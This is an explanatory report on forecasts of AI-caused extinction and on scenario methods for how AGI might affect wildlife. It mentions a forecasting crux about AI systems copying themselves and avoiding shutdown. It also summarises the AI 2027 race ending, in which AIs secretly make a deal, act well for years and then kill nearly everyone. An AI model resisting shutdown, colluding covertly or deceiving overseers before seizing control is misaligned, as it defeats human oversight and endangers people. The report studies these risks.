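| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Only about 30 AI experts answered, so a few different answers could have moved their median. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 6% for experts in all fields and 1% for superforecasters.

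Doubters argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task because millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied, much as Soares does, that an AI could kill people just by using up resources or cooling the planet.

After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Test question (d) has no such condition, so the lower figure in each pair applies. If the superforecasters' two figures were consistent, the chance of AGI arriving by 2070 would be at most 22.5%, because 22.5% multiplied by 1% already accounts for the whole 0.225%. But the figures may not be consistent, because each is the median of many people's answers and few people check such answers against each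 other.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Researchers usually mark a forecast with the Brier score:

score = (*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.3(1 − *f*)² + 0.7*f*², which is lowest when *f* is 0.3.

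The Brier score can't settle the argument about extinction, because nobody could score the forecasts if people died out, and the scores would differ too little to mean anything if they didn't. If people are still around in 2100, an expert who said 3% will score 0.0009 and a superforecaster who said 0.38% will score 0.00001. Telling the two views apart would take about a hundred separate risks of the same size. Roughly three of them would happen if the experts were right, and probably none if the superforecasters were.

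For questions about dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would answer, and the closest predictions earned the best scores. The method assumes that people who think hard about a question will reach similar answers. But if a group shares a mistaken belief, participants score best by predicting that mistake.

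The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (five people). Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The top scorers' low figures are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

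### How the first forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
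| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, but one misjudgement about the pace of language models would produce all four results, so they are not four separate mistakes.

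The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about machines that take carbon dioxide straight out of the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes captured, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million. An error of that size matters for a baseline for the biosphere because many climate plans rely on these machines.

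Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Simple rules suit such questions but might not suit questions about AGI.

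The institute also found practically no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about risk by 2100, so an assessor can't use the results so far to choose between 0.38% and 3%. An assessor could reasonably raise the superforecasters' figure somewhat, because people who underestimated AI's progress probably also expected AGI too late. But their estimate also depends on what AGI would do, and an exam benchmark is weak evidence about that.

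### The 2026 panel and the date of AGI

Since 2025, the institute has asked the same people new survey questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the survey, describes the answers of 339 experts. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

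The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a forecasting round held in April and May 2026. It counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

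Summarising this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the condition. Multiplying by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from different people don't combine exactly. The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI exists. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised that report after readers found an error in how it had presented another question of this type.

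Other forecasters expect much faster progress. Murphy and colleagues note that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence. The group behind the scenario "AI 2027" forecasts a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group has moved its expected dates slightly earlier. An AI system could pass that milestone well before it outperformed good lawyers, accountants and teachers, so the forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones.

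There is some evidence that the panel's experts underestimate how fast AI will progress, at least in software. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed, METR published a single new result that roughly doubled the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes fewer than one and a half more doublings, so the experts would be right only if progress slowed to roughly one doubling every three years.

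In May and June 2026, the panel gave probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts' median probability of this happening by 2100 was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Someone who accepted these medians and gave the second scenario a 25% chance and the first 75% would put the overall risk at 4%.

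### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement, so they were not a random sample of the field.

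The participants read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried expert 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

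Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't explain the gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

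The institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. In one of its illustrations, a worried person who starts at 25% sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. They would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, which gives a weighted average of 25%. The best crux the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

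Many sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things. A forecaster's probability of extinction may therefore depend more on which starting point seems natural to them than on what they know about AI.

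### The record of long-range forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been, but mostly couldn't. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to score, and it was about 10 parts per million too high.

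Even clear forecasts rarely came with a probability. Without one, it's hard to judge a forecaster who was right half the time, because that record is good for someone who was 50% sure of each prediction and terrible for someone who was 90% sure. Researchers also seldom compared forecasts with a simple rule, so nobody can tell whether the correct ones were just easy. The best-known exercises apparently had no plan for checking the results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser concludes that the past offers little guidance either way, so it doesn't support the view that long-range forecasts always fail.

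A better test came from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them once 25 years had passed since the 1997 round. The forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they did the same for border changes. The researchers chose these topics to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, because such changes are uncommon but do happen.

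Specialists in nuclear weapons had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else. They clearly beat a rule that assumed no change and a rule that gave every country the average rate of change over 10 and 25 years. Specialists in border disputes scored 0.097, no better than the others' 0.092, and as forecasts looked further ahead, errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. However, only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries changed their nuclear status.

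These results are mildly encouraging for forecasts of quantities that change slowly, such as forest cover, but less so for forecasts about AGI. By 1988 specialists had more than forty years of experience with nuclear weapons and could see which countries were building reactors. A forecaster asked about AGI's effects is more like someone asked in 1930 which countries would have atomic bombs.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe a mistake that anyone estimating a risk over decades can make. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one in a century is:

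1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

When people estimate the chance over a century of an event that has a 1% chance of happening each year, some add up the yearly chances and get 100%, while others still answer 1%. People more often guess too low, because once they have judged an event unlikely, they don't raise the figure enough for a longer period.

### What a single percentage hides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) argues that a probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He imagines that you have seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. From those faces, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know only that between one and four of the six faces have stars. Lohn calls the lower limit, 1/6, your belief and the upper limit, 4/6, the plausibility of a star. The gap between them measures how much you don't know.

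Two experts can both put the chance of extinction from AI at 25% and mean very different things. One may have solid evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to extinction and three-quarters pointing against. The other may have almost none, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, which keeps the same one-to-three ratio. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. The answers would help them decide whether to pay for more research, since new evidence could easily change the second expert's mind. They would help less with deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the second expert's range of 0.1% to 99.7% could justify almost any budget.

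For the first half of test question (d), the best available range is about 0.4% to 3%, the tournament's two medians. In the tournament, the estimated chance of extinction was between a sixth and a quarter of the estimated chance of catastrophe. As a rough check, applying that ratio to the 4% calculated from the 2026 panel's answers gives 0.7% to 1%. Some serious people give estimates far outside the range. The worried group, for example, gave 20%, though its definition was slightly wider. All of these figures summarise opinion, and nobody has shown that such opinions are accurate this far ahead.

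### Human extinction and other species

The tournament and the panel both define an AI catastrophe by the number of human deaths, so their figures don't measure what forecasters expect for other species. The effect on other species would depend heavily on how people died. Tournament participants mentioned engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains, the loss of resources and a colder planet as possible causes.

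A disease that killed only people would leave farmland to grow wild and end hunting and fishing, so most wild species would benefit, although livestock and animals that depend on conservationists might not. Nuclear war could block sunlight with soot and kill a great deal of wildlife, but many species would probably survive and recover. An AI that took the land for its own purposes, or froze the planet, would kill people and most other life at the surface. The second half of (d) therefore covers outcomes ranging from a large gain for wildlife to an almost total loss, measured against the baseline.

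Human extinction and ecological collapse could each happen without the other, so the probability of human extinction is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of ecological collapse.

Conservation scientists look ahead using a method called horizon scanning. Since 2010, the Cambridge biologist William Sutherland and colleagues have published a yearly scan in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. Participants propose developments that could matter a great deal but few conservationists have noticed. They score the list privately, meet to debate it, and then score it again. The fifteen highest-scoring topics go into the article. The first list included microplastics, which were then little known to the public.

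*The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, a 2025 scan in the same journal, applied the approach to AI. Conservation scientists and AI specialists chose 21 promising uses, such as finding undescribed species and monitoring the wildlife trade, and discussed some harms, including the loss of field skills. The scan covers tools for conservationists, not an economy run by AGI. Horizon scans also rank topics instead of giving them probabilities, so although they might have drawn attention to CFCs earlier, they can't provide a figure to compare with the tournament's.

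### Splitting a claim into steps

An assessor can estimate the probability of a claim about wildlife by splitting it into conditional steps, such as the four conditions behind Soares's prediction, and multiplying their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI's effects on people. Hadshar lists the probabilities of Carlsmith's first four steps as 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%. Multiplied together, they give about a 14% chance that AI systems would seek power in unintended and highly damaging ways by 2070.

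One example is the claim "AGI causes the loss of most wild vertebrates by 2100", meaning that their total mass ends up less than half of what it would have been without AGI. Fish make up nearly all of that mass, so for the claim to be true, the damage would have to reach the oceans. The two sets of numbers below are invented, but a sensible person could defend either.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Assessor A | Assessor B |
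|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2070 | 50% | 90% |
| The economy's use of energy and materials then grows at least tenfold by 2100 | 20% | 60% |
| Most of that growth takes place on Earth | 50% | 80% |
| Neither people nor AGI systems protect most habitats | 40% | 70% |
| The damage reaches the oceans and halves the mass of wild vertebrates | 30% | 70% |
| All five | 0.6% | 21% |

A and B differ by at most a factor of three on any step, but their final answers differ by a factor of 35. Both could call their estimates careful, yet A would probably treat the danger as minor and B as one of the most serious facing the natural world.

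Splitting the claim can also add errors. Assessor A may have chosen 40% for the fourth step while picturing today's governments and nature reserves. But that step applies only if industry has already grown tenfold on Earth, which is more likely in a world where protection is weak. Raising the figure to 80% would double A's answer.

The five steps also describe only one route. AGI might instead lead to a war, an engineered organism that spreads through the sea, or a failed attempt to cool the climate. If A thought those routes added 2%, the total would be 2.6%, and the five steps would account for less than a quarter of it.

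Adding steps also tends to lower the final probability, because people hesitate to call any step 99% certain. Ten steps estimated at 95% each multiply to about 60%, even if every step is in fact nearly certain. Listing alternative routes to the outcome tends to raise the probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people give an event a higher total probability when its possible causes are listed separately than when one general description covers them all.

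Averaging causes a less obvious error. Suppose a third person thinks A and B are equally likely to be right. Averaging their figures for each step and then multiplying gives 5%, but averaging their final answers gives 11%. The second method is correct here because if B's high figure for the growth of industry is right, B's high figure for the oceans is probably right too.

As a safeguard, an assessor can write down a probability for the whole claim before splitting it into steps. If multiplying the steps' probabilities gives a very different number, either the first guess was careless or something is missing from the steps, and the assessor can check which.

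## Building scenarios for the biosphere and testing them

Two assessors who put the chance of an ecological disaster at 0.6% and 21% may never agree, but they can still work out together what would happen to forests if industry grew tenfold in thirty years, without having to estimate how likely that growth is. A good set of scenarios can show which plans would fail under which circumstances, before anyone knows which circumstances will arise.

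### From storylines to species

Climate scientists have the most practice at building scenarios. Since 2017, much of their work has used the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how societies might develop until 2100 if governments adopted no new climate policies.

| Pathway | Storyline | People in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | People waste less, eat less meat and share wealth more evenly | 7 billion |
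| SSP2, middle of the road | Past trends roughly continue | 9 billion |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Countries turn inward, and technology advances slowly | 12.6 billion |
| SSP4, inequality | A rich, educated minority pulls away from everyone else | 9.3 billion |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Economies grow fast on coal, oil and gas | 7.4 billion |

Researchers turn each storyline into numbers in stages:

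1. Demographers and economists estimate every country's population, education and income.
2. Computer models of the economy calculate how much energy, food and timber people would want and the cheapest way to supply them. This gives greenhouse gas emissions and the total area of cropland, pasture and forest.
3. Other programs spread those areas over a world map with cells about 25 kilometres across.
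4. Climate models calculate temperature and rainfall from the emissions.
5. Ecologists estimate what the new map and the new climate would do to species.

The simplest tool for the last stage is the species–area relationship:

*S* = *c* × *A*^*z*

In the formula *S* = *cA*^*z*, *S* is the number of species, *A* is the area of habitat, *c* is a constant for the region and *z* is often about 0.25. If half of a forest disappears, 0.5^0.25, or 84%, of its species can survive in what remains, and the other 16% eventually die out, which may take decades or centuries. The formula doesn't account for which half disappeared, so many ecologists now use more detailed models. In 2024 Henrique Pereira and colleagues compared several of these models and found that changes in land use had reduced biodiversity by 2 to 11% during the 20th century, depending on the measure. The estimates vary this much even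 though researchers know roughly how land use changed in that century, so a perfect map of future land use would still leave a wide range of possible effects on species.

The SSPs come without probabilities, as did an earlier set of scenarios. In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to this practice, arguing that if the experts gave no probabilities, readers would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the earlier scenarios, replied that the future of societies depends on choices people have not made yet, so there are no frequencies to measure. Schneider's worry proved reasonable, as many later studies described the highest-emissions scenario as "business as usual", although it assumed an enormous expansion of coal and nobody had shown that it was likely.

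### Futures that people want

IPBES uses a different approach, the Nature Futures Framework. It is a triangle whose corners are three reasons to value nature: for its own sake, for what it provides to society, and as part of people's culture. A group places the future it wants somewhere in the triangle and works out which policies could lead there.

Suppose the group is discussing a river. People who value it for its own sake might remove the dams and let it flood. Those who care most about its benefits to society might manage its wetlands to clean drinking water, and those who see it as part of their culture might put traditional fishing first. An AGI told to "protect nature" would have to choose among the same three approaches.

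The framework covers only futures that somebody wants. IPBES designed it that way because earlier scenarios mostly compared degrees of damage. It can help people decide what they want AGI to protect, but an assessor needs another method to explore how that protection might fail.

### Growth the pathways leave out

None of the five SSP storylines includes AGI, and neither does the Nature Futures Framework. In SSP5, the fastest-growing pathway, the world economy grows by about 3% a year on average until 2100, and energy demand as much as triples. If energy use grew by 26% a year, Binder's slowest growth rate for an automated economy, it would triple in less than five years.

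Modellers could not represent such an economy just by raising the growth rate. Their models usually assume that the number of workers and their education limit what an economy can produce, and capable robots would remove that limit. The estimates of how quickly people can open mines or build power stations are also based on human labour. The SSPs are still useful for the baseline and for cases in which AGI arrives but growth stays slow.

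### Twelve outcomes and four trajectories

Scenarios about AI include faster growth but cover little about other species. The best-known list is in *Life 3.0* (2017), where the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes after superintelligence, ranging from a benevolent AI dictator to human self-destruction. He compares them by asking whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, whether humans are in control, safe and happy, and whether anything is conscious. He doesn't ask equivalent questions about forests or wild animals.

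A reader can infer some of the answers. In the "libertarian utopia", machines have their own zones, which contain factories and computers but no biological life, so the fate of wildlife depends on how large those zones become. The benevolent dictator divides the Earth into sectors and gives one to wildlife, mainly as a place for people to visit. In the "zookeeper" outcome, the zoo houses people rather than wildlife.

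*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), a paper by Seth Baum and colleagues, takes a much longer view. It sorts the whole future of civilisation into four types of path:

- a status quo trajectory, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is
- a catastrophe trajectory, in which one or more events do it serious harm
- a technological transformation trajectory, in which radical technology puts it on a different course
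- an astronomical trajectory, in which it expands beyond the Earth

Baum and colleagues conclude that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of astronomical processes such as the Sun's slow brightening, which will make the Earth too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years. The four types describe what happens to civilisation, so each could include very different outcomes for wildlife; a technological transformation, for example, might restore the forests or pave them over.

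*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) has a similar gap. It groups the impacts under science, cooperation, power, the way people form beliefs, and values, with no separate heading for ecosystems. Under science, it mentions the speculative danger that someone could use AI to create tiny self-replicating machines that outcompete organic life.

### Both endings of "AI 2027"

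*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is far more detailed. It follows a fictional American company month by month until the company builds superintelligence at the end of 2027. The work drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from over 100 people. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, so it is offered as a forecast as well as a scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that guessing the strategy of systems more capable than people is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They made specific guesses anyway, because other people can check a concrete story and explain where they think it goes wrong.

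The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, American and Chinese AI systems secretly make a deal, and a joint successor takes charge of a rapidly growing robot economy. By early 2030 robots and factories have filled large parts of the ocean. They then spread over the prairies and icecaps, and in the middle of the year the AI kills nearly everyone because people are in its way. It keeps the genomes of all animals and plants in a memory bank, but the species are gone. *AI 2027* adds in a note that if the Earth mattered to the AI, it could preserve the planet and take materials from Mercury and the asteroids instead.

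The ecological part of this story fits poorly with its robot production figures. At the end of 2028, the factories are making a million robots a month, and production doubles in somewhat less than a year. Even if it doubled every six months, there would be only about 45 million robots by early 2030, or little more than one per square kilometre if they were spread over a tenth of the ocean. Growth might speed up, and factories take up space too, but the sea would probably fill up years later than in the story.

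In the "slowdown" ending, the company replaces its dangerous AI with one that people can control. The robot economy still grows very fast, and by 2030 people have fusion power, clean cities and rockets leaving for other planets. The ending comes closest to discussing wild species in a safety test, when testers ask an AI for the most dangerous thing it could do. It produces plans for "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. Nobody releases them, but readers never learn whether the factories destroyed the forests.

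Early in 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable ones had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held throughout, superintelligence would arrive around May 2029 instead of December 2027, as in the scenario. They have also said that they considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published, though their median dates were somewhat later. Their grades so far cover only AI and the companies building it, so they provide hardly any evidence about how fast robots could spread across an ocean.

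### Preserves over 99% of the world

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced the plan to a podcast audience, say the economy would still roughly double every year.

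The scenario is better for wildlife, with historic and nature preserves covering 99% of the world by 2036. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, asks who would bring this about and how. Nature reserves cover 18.43% today, and governments are already struggling to reach 30% by 2030.

The essay considers two explanations. People might leave the land for jobs and cheap housing in dense new cities. Buildings would then decay, and the countryside would go wild without a plan. Or somebody might negotiate the change with everyone who lives there, which the essay considers as large a task as the slowdown itself. AI might not make this task easy, because only local people have much of the knowledge needed to look after a particular place. These problems are serious for historic villages but matter less for animals such as wolves and deer, which often do well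 on abandoned farmland.

One reader replied that AGI would need at most 1% of the planet's surface at first, and probably far less. Solar farms covering 1% of the surface would supply about two and a half times the energy the world uses today. If energy use grew as fast as output, an economy that started at today's size and doubled every year would need more than that within a year and a half. The preserves therefore depend on most new industry moving into space almost immediately, as the scenario assumes.

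### Building four cases

An assessor who wants to know about forests has to build scenarios that include them. A common method is to choose two important, uncertain drivers and combine their extremes. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, does this for AI. Its drivers are whether AI improves fast or gradually and whether one organisation or many develop it.

For the biosphere, two useful drivers are how fast industry grows after AGI and how much those in control, whether people, AI systems or both, value wild ecosystems. The assessor then fixes all other assumptions. In this example, AGI arrives in 2040, when the world uses as much energy as it does today. Industry stays on Earth, people survive, and the assessor looks at the result in 2070.

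Each driver must then be defined precisely enough to give numbers. Slow growth means energy use rises by 2% a year, and fast growth means 10%. "Protective" controllers get half their energy from nuclear power, build on land that people have already altered, and return pasture to nature. "Indifferent" controllers get all their energy from solar farms on land and build wherever it is cheapest. All the figures for 2070 are illustrative. The solar farm areas follow from the growth rates, and the other areas are invented.

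| Share of the Earth's land | Today | Slow, protective | Slow, indifferent | Fast, protective | Fast, indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | under 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 12% | 24% |
| Crops and livestock | 35% | 20% | 38% | 20% | 30% |
| Towns, mines and factories | 2% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Everything else | 63% | 76% | 56% | 61% | 36% |
| *Energy use compared with today* | *1* | *1.8* | *1.8* | *17* | *17* |

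"Everything else" includes ice and desert, so it overstates the room for wildlife. The species–area formula gives a rough estimate of the losses. Shrinking this land from 63% to 36% would eventually eliminate about 13% of the species that live only there, compared with 3% in the slow, indifferent case and 1% in the fast, protective one. The actual losses would depend on where the building happened.

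The assessor can now follow the consequences for different kinds of life:

| | Slow, protective | Slow, indifferent | Fast, protective | Fast, indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | Spread over old pasture | Keep shrinking slowly | Keep most of their area, but mines and power lines divide them | Survive mainly on steep or cold ground |
| Large land animals | Recover over decades | Decline much as they would without AGI | Survive in large reserves | Survive in a few places or in zoos |
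| Oceans | Recover where fishing stops, but keep warming | Lose more fish and keep warming | Lose some sea-bed habitat to mining | Lose life to mining and pollution over wide areas |
| Microbes | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

In the fast, indifferent case, builders would look for flat, sunny land near their factories, which includes much of the world's grassland. Migrating herds would lose their routes before they ran out of grass. Large animals would disappear sooner than small ones because they need more space and breed more slowly. Industry would need far more metal as it grew, and once the best mines on land ran out, it might mine the seabed. The mix of microbes in the soil would change, but those deep underground would hardly be affected.

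### Reading the four cases

In all four cases, microbes survive, mining increases, the oceans continue to warm, and waste heat adds no more than about 0.2 °C. An assessor can rely on these shared results more than on any single case, but has to check whether they result only from how the cases were set up. The waste heat result, for example, depends on capping growth at 10% a year and would be false at Binder's 26%.

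Industry's need for new energy depends only on growth, and in this example the area of farmland depends mostly on what the controllers value. The fate of large animals depends on both. People who disagree about whether lions will survive can therefore find out whether they disagree about growth or about what the controllers will value.

The date matters too. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would reach 117 times today's level by 2090. Even if nuclear power supplied half of that energy, solar farms would cover about 80% of the land. Unless protective controllers stopped the growth or moved industry off the Earth well before then, their world would become much like the one under indifferent controllers.

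### Early signs

A sign is informative if it is much more likely in one scenario than in another. World energy use usually grows by about 2% a year. Suppose an assessor thinks it has an 80% chance of growing by more than 5% a year for three years running early in a fast scenario, but only a 5% chance in a slow one. Seeing such growth would multiply the odds of the fast scenario by 16, so someone who had considered the two equally likely would then be 94% sure of the fast one.

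Good signs of what the controllers value are harder to find. An indifferent AGI that still needed people's cooperation might promise to protect forests, just as a protective one might. In "AI 2027", the AI behaves well for years before it attacks. If a protective AGI has a 90% chance of making the promise and an indifferent one has a 70% chance, the promise raises a 50% chance that the AGI is protective only to 56%.

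| What to watch | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use grows by more than 5% a year for three years | Fast growth | It could be a recovery from a recession |
| Robots build most of a new robot factory | Fast growth | One showpiece factory may be impossible to copy cheaply |
| The United States and China verify limits on AI development | Slower growth for a time | Industry could still grow fast with the AI it already has |
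| AI-run companies avoid wild land even where building there is legal and cheaper | Protective controllers | They may be protecting their reputation |
| Governments cancel reserves to make room for mines or power | Indifferent controllers | One country may not be typical |

Rapid growth in data centres is a poor sign of fast industrial growth. It is already happening, and it could continue in either case.

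### How scenarios mislead

Vivid detail makes a story seem more likely, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 Tversky and his colleague Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about events in the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States would suspend diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. Another gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely, because it is one of the ways the first could happen.

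An assessor can notice this mistake by removing details from the scenario. The race ending of "AI 2027" includes a secret deal between two AI systems, a fake peace treaty and a chemical trigger for the biological weapons. If the grasslands would disappear under solar panels without any of these, the assessor should estimate how likely that simpler claim is. If the estimate falls when the details are gone, the details had probably inflated it.

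Authors may also share blind spots. The experts "AI 2027" mentions consulting worked on AI technology and AI governance. CFG had its own outside experts but also collected informal feedback from the "AI 2027" team, so agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than it looks. Assessors can look for blind spots by listing what each scenario measures and who commented on it, then asking somebody from another field, such as a fisheries scientist, to write a version.

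Sometimes the future falls outside every scenario in a set. The IEA's scenarios, even those with ambitious climate policies, repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power in the 2000s and 2010s. The four cases above leave out war, an engineered organism, AI systems with conflicting values and a new pollutant that behaves like CFCs. Assessors can look for such gaps by checking whether any of the cases could include something similar to past surprises, and by continuing to compare the set with events. If fish numbers collapsed while growth was slow and land use hardly changed, they would need a fifth case.

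### Choosing a plan without probabilities

The four cases illustrate deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. In the early 2000s Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method for handling it called robust decision making. Analysts test a plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, change it and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably in almost every future, even if another would do better in the most likely one. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to prepare for droughts whose probability their experts couldn't agree on.

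Suppose a conservation fund can spend its money on protecting land, on storing seeds and frozen animal cells, or equally on both. The table gives invented figures for how many of 1,000 threatened species are still alive or recoverable in 2070.

| | Slow, protective | Slow, indifferent | Fast, protective | Fast, indifferent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect land | 950 | 900 | 850 | 200 | 200 |
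| Store samples | 850 | 700 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| Half on each | 930 | 850 | 840 | 370 | 50 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in that case. Protecting land is the best plan in three cases, but in the fast, indifferent case it saves 200 fewer species than storing samples would. Splitting the money is never the best plan, but its regret is never more than 50 species, so it is the most robust of the three plans.

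That conclusion depends on whether a frozen sample counts as a surviving species. The AI in "AI 2027" keeps every genome, but few conservationists would call that a success. In the fast, indifferent case, perhaps nobody would ever turn the frozen samples back into living animals and plants. If only living populations count, storing samples might save 100 species in that case, and splitting the money might save 180. Protecting land would then be the best plan in all four cases.

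Storage has worked on a small scale. In 2015 researchers withdrew crop seeds from the vault on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, after war cut them off from their own seed bank in Syria. They grew plants from the seeds and sent new seeds back. In 2020 scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988. But the seeds of about 8% of plant species die when dried, so ordinary seed banks can't keep them. Frozen cells also don't preserve behavior that animals learn from each other, such as the migration routes of cranes.

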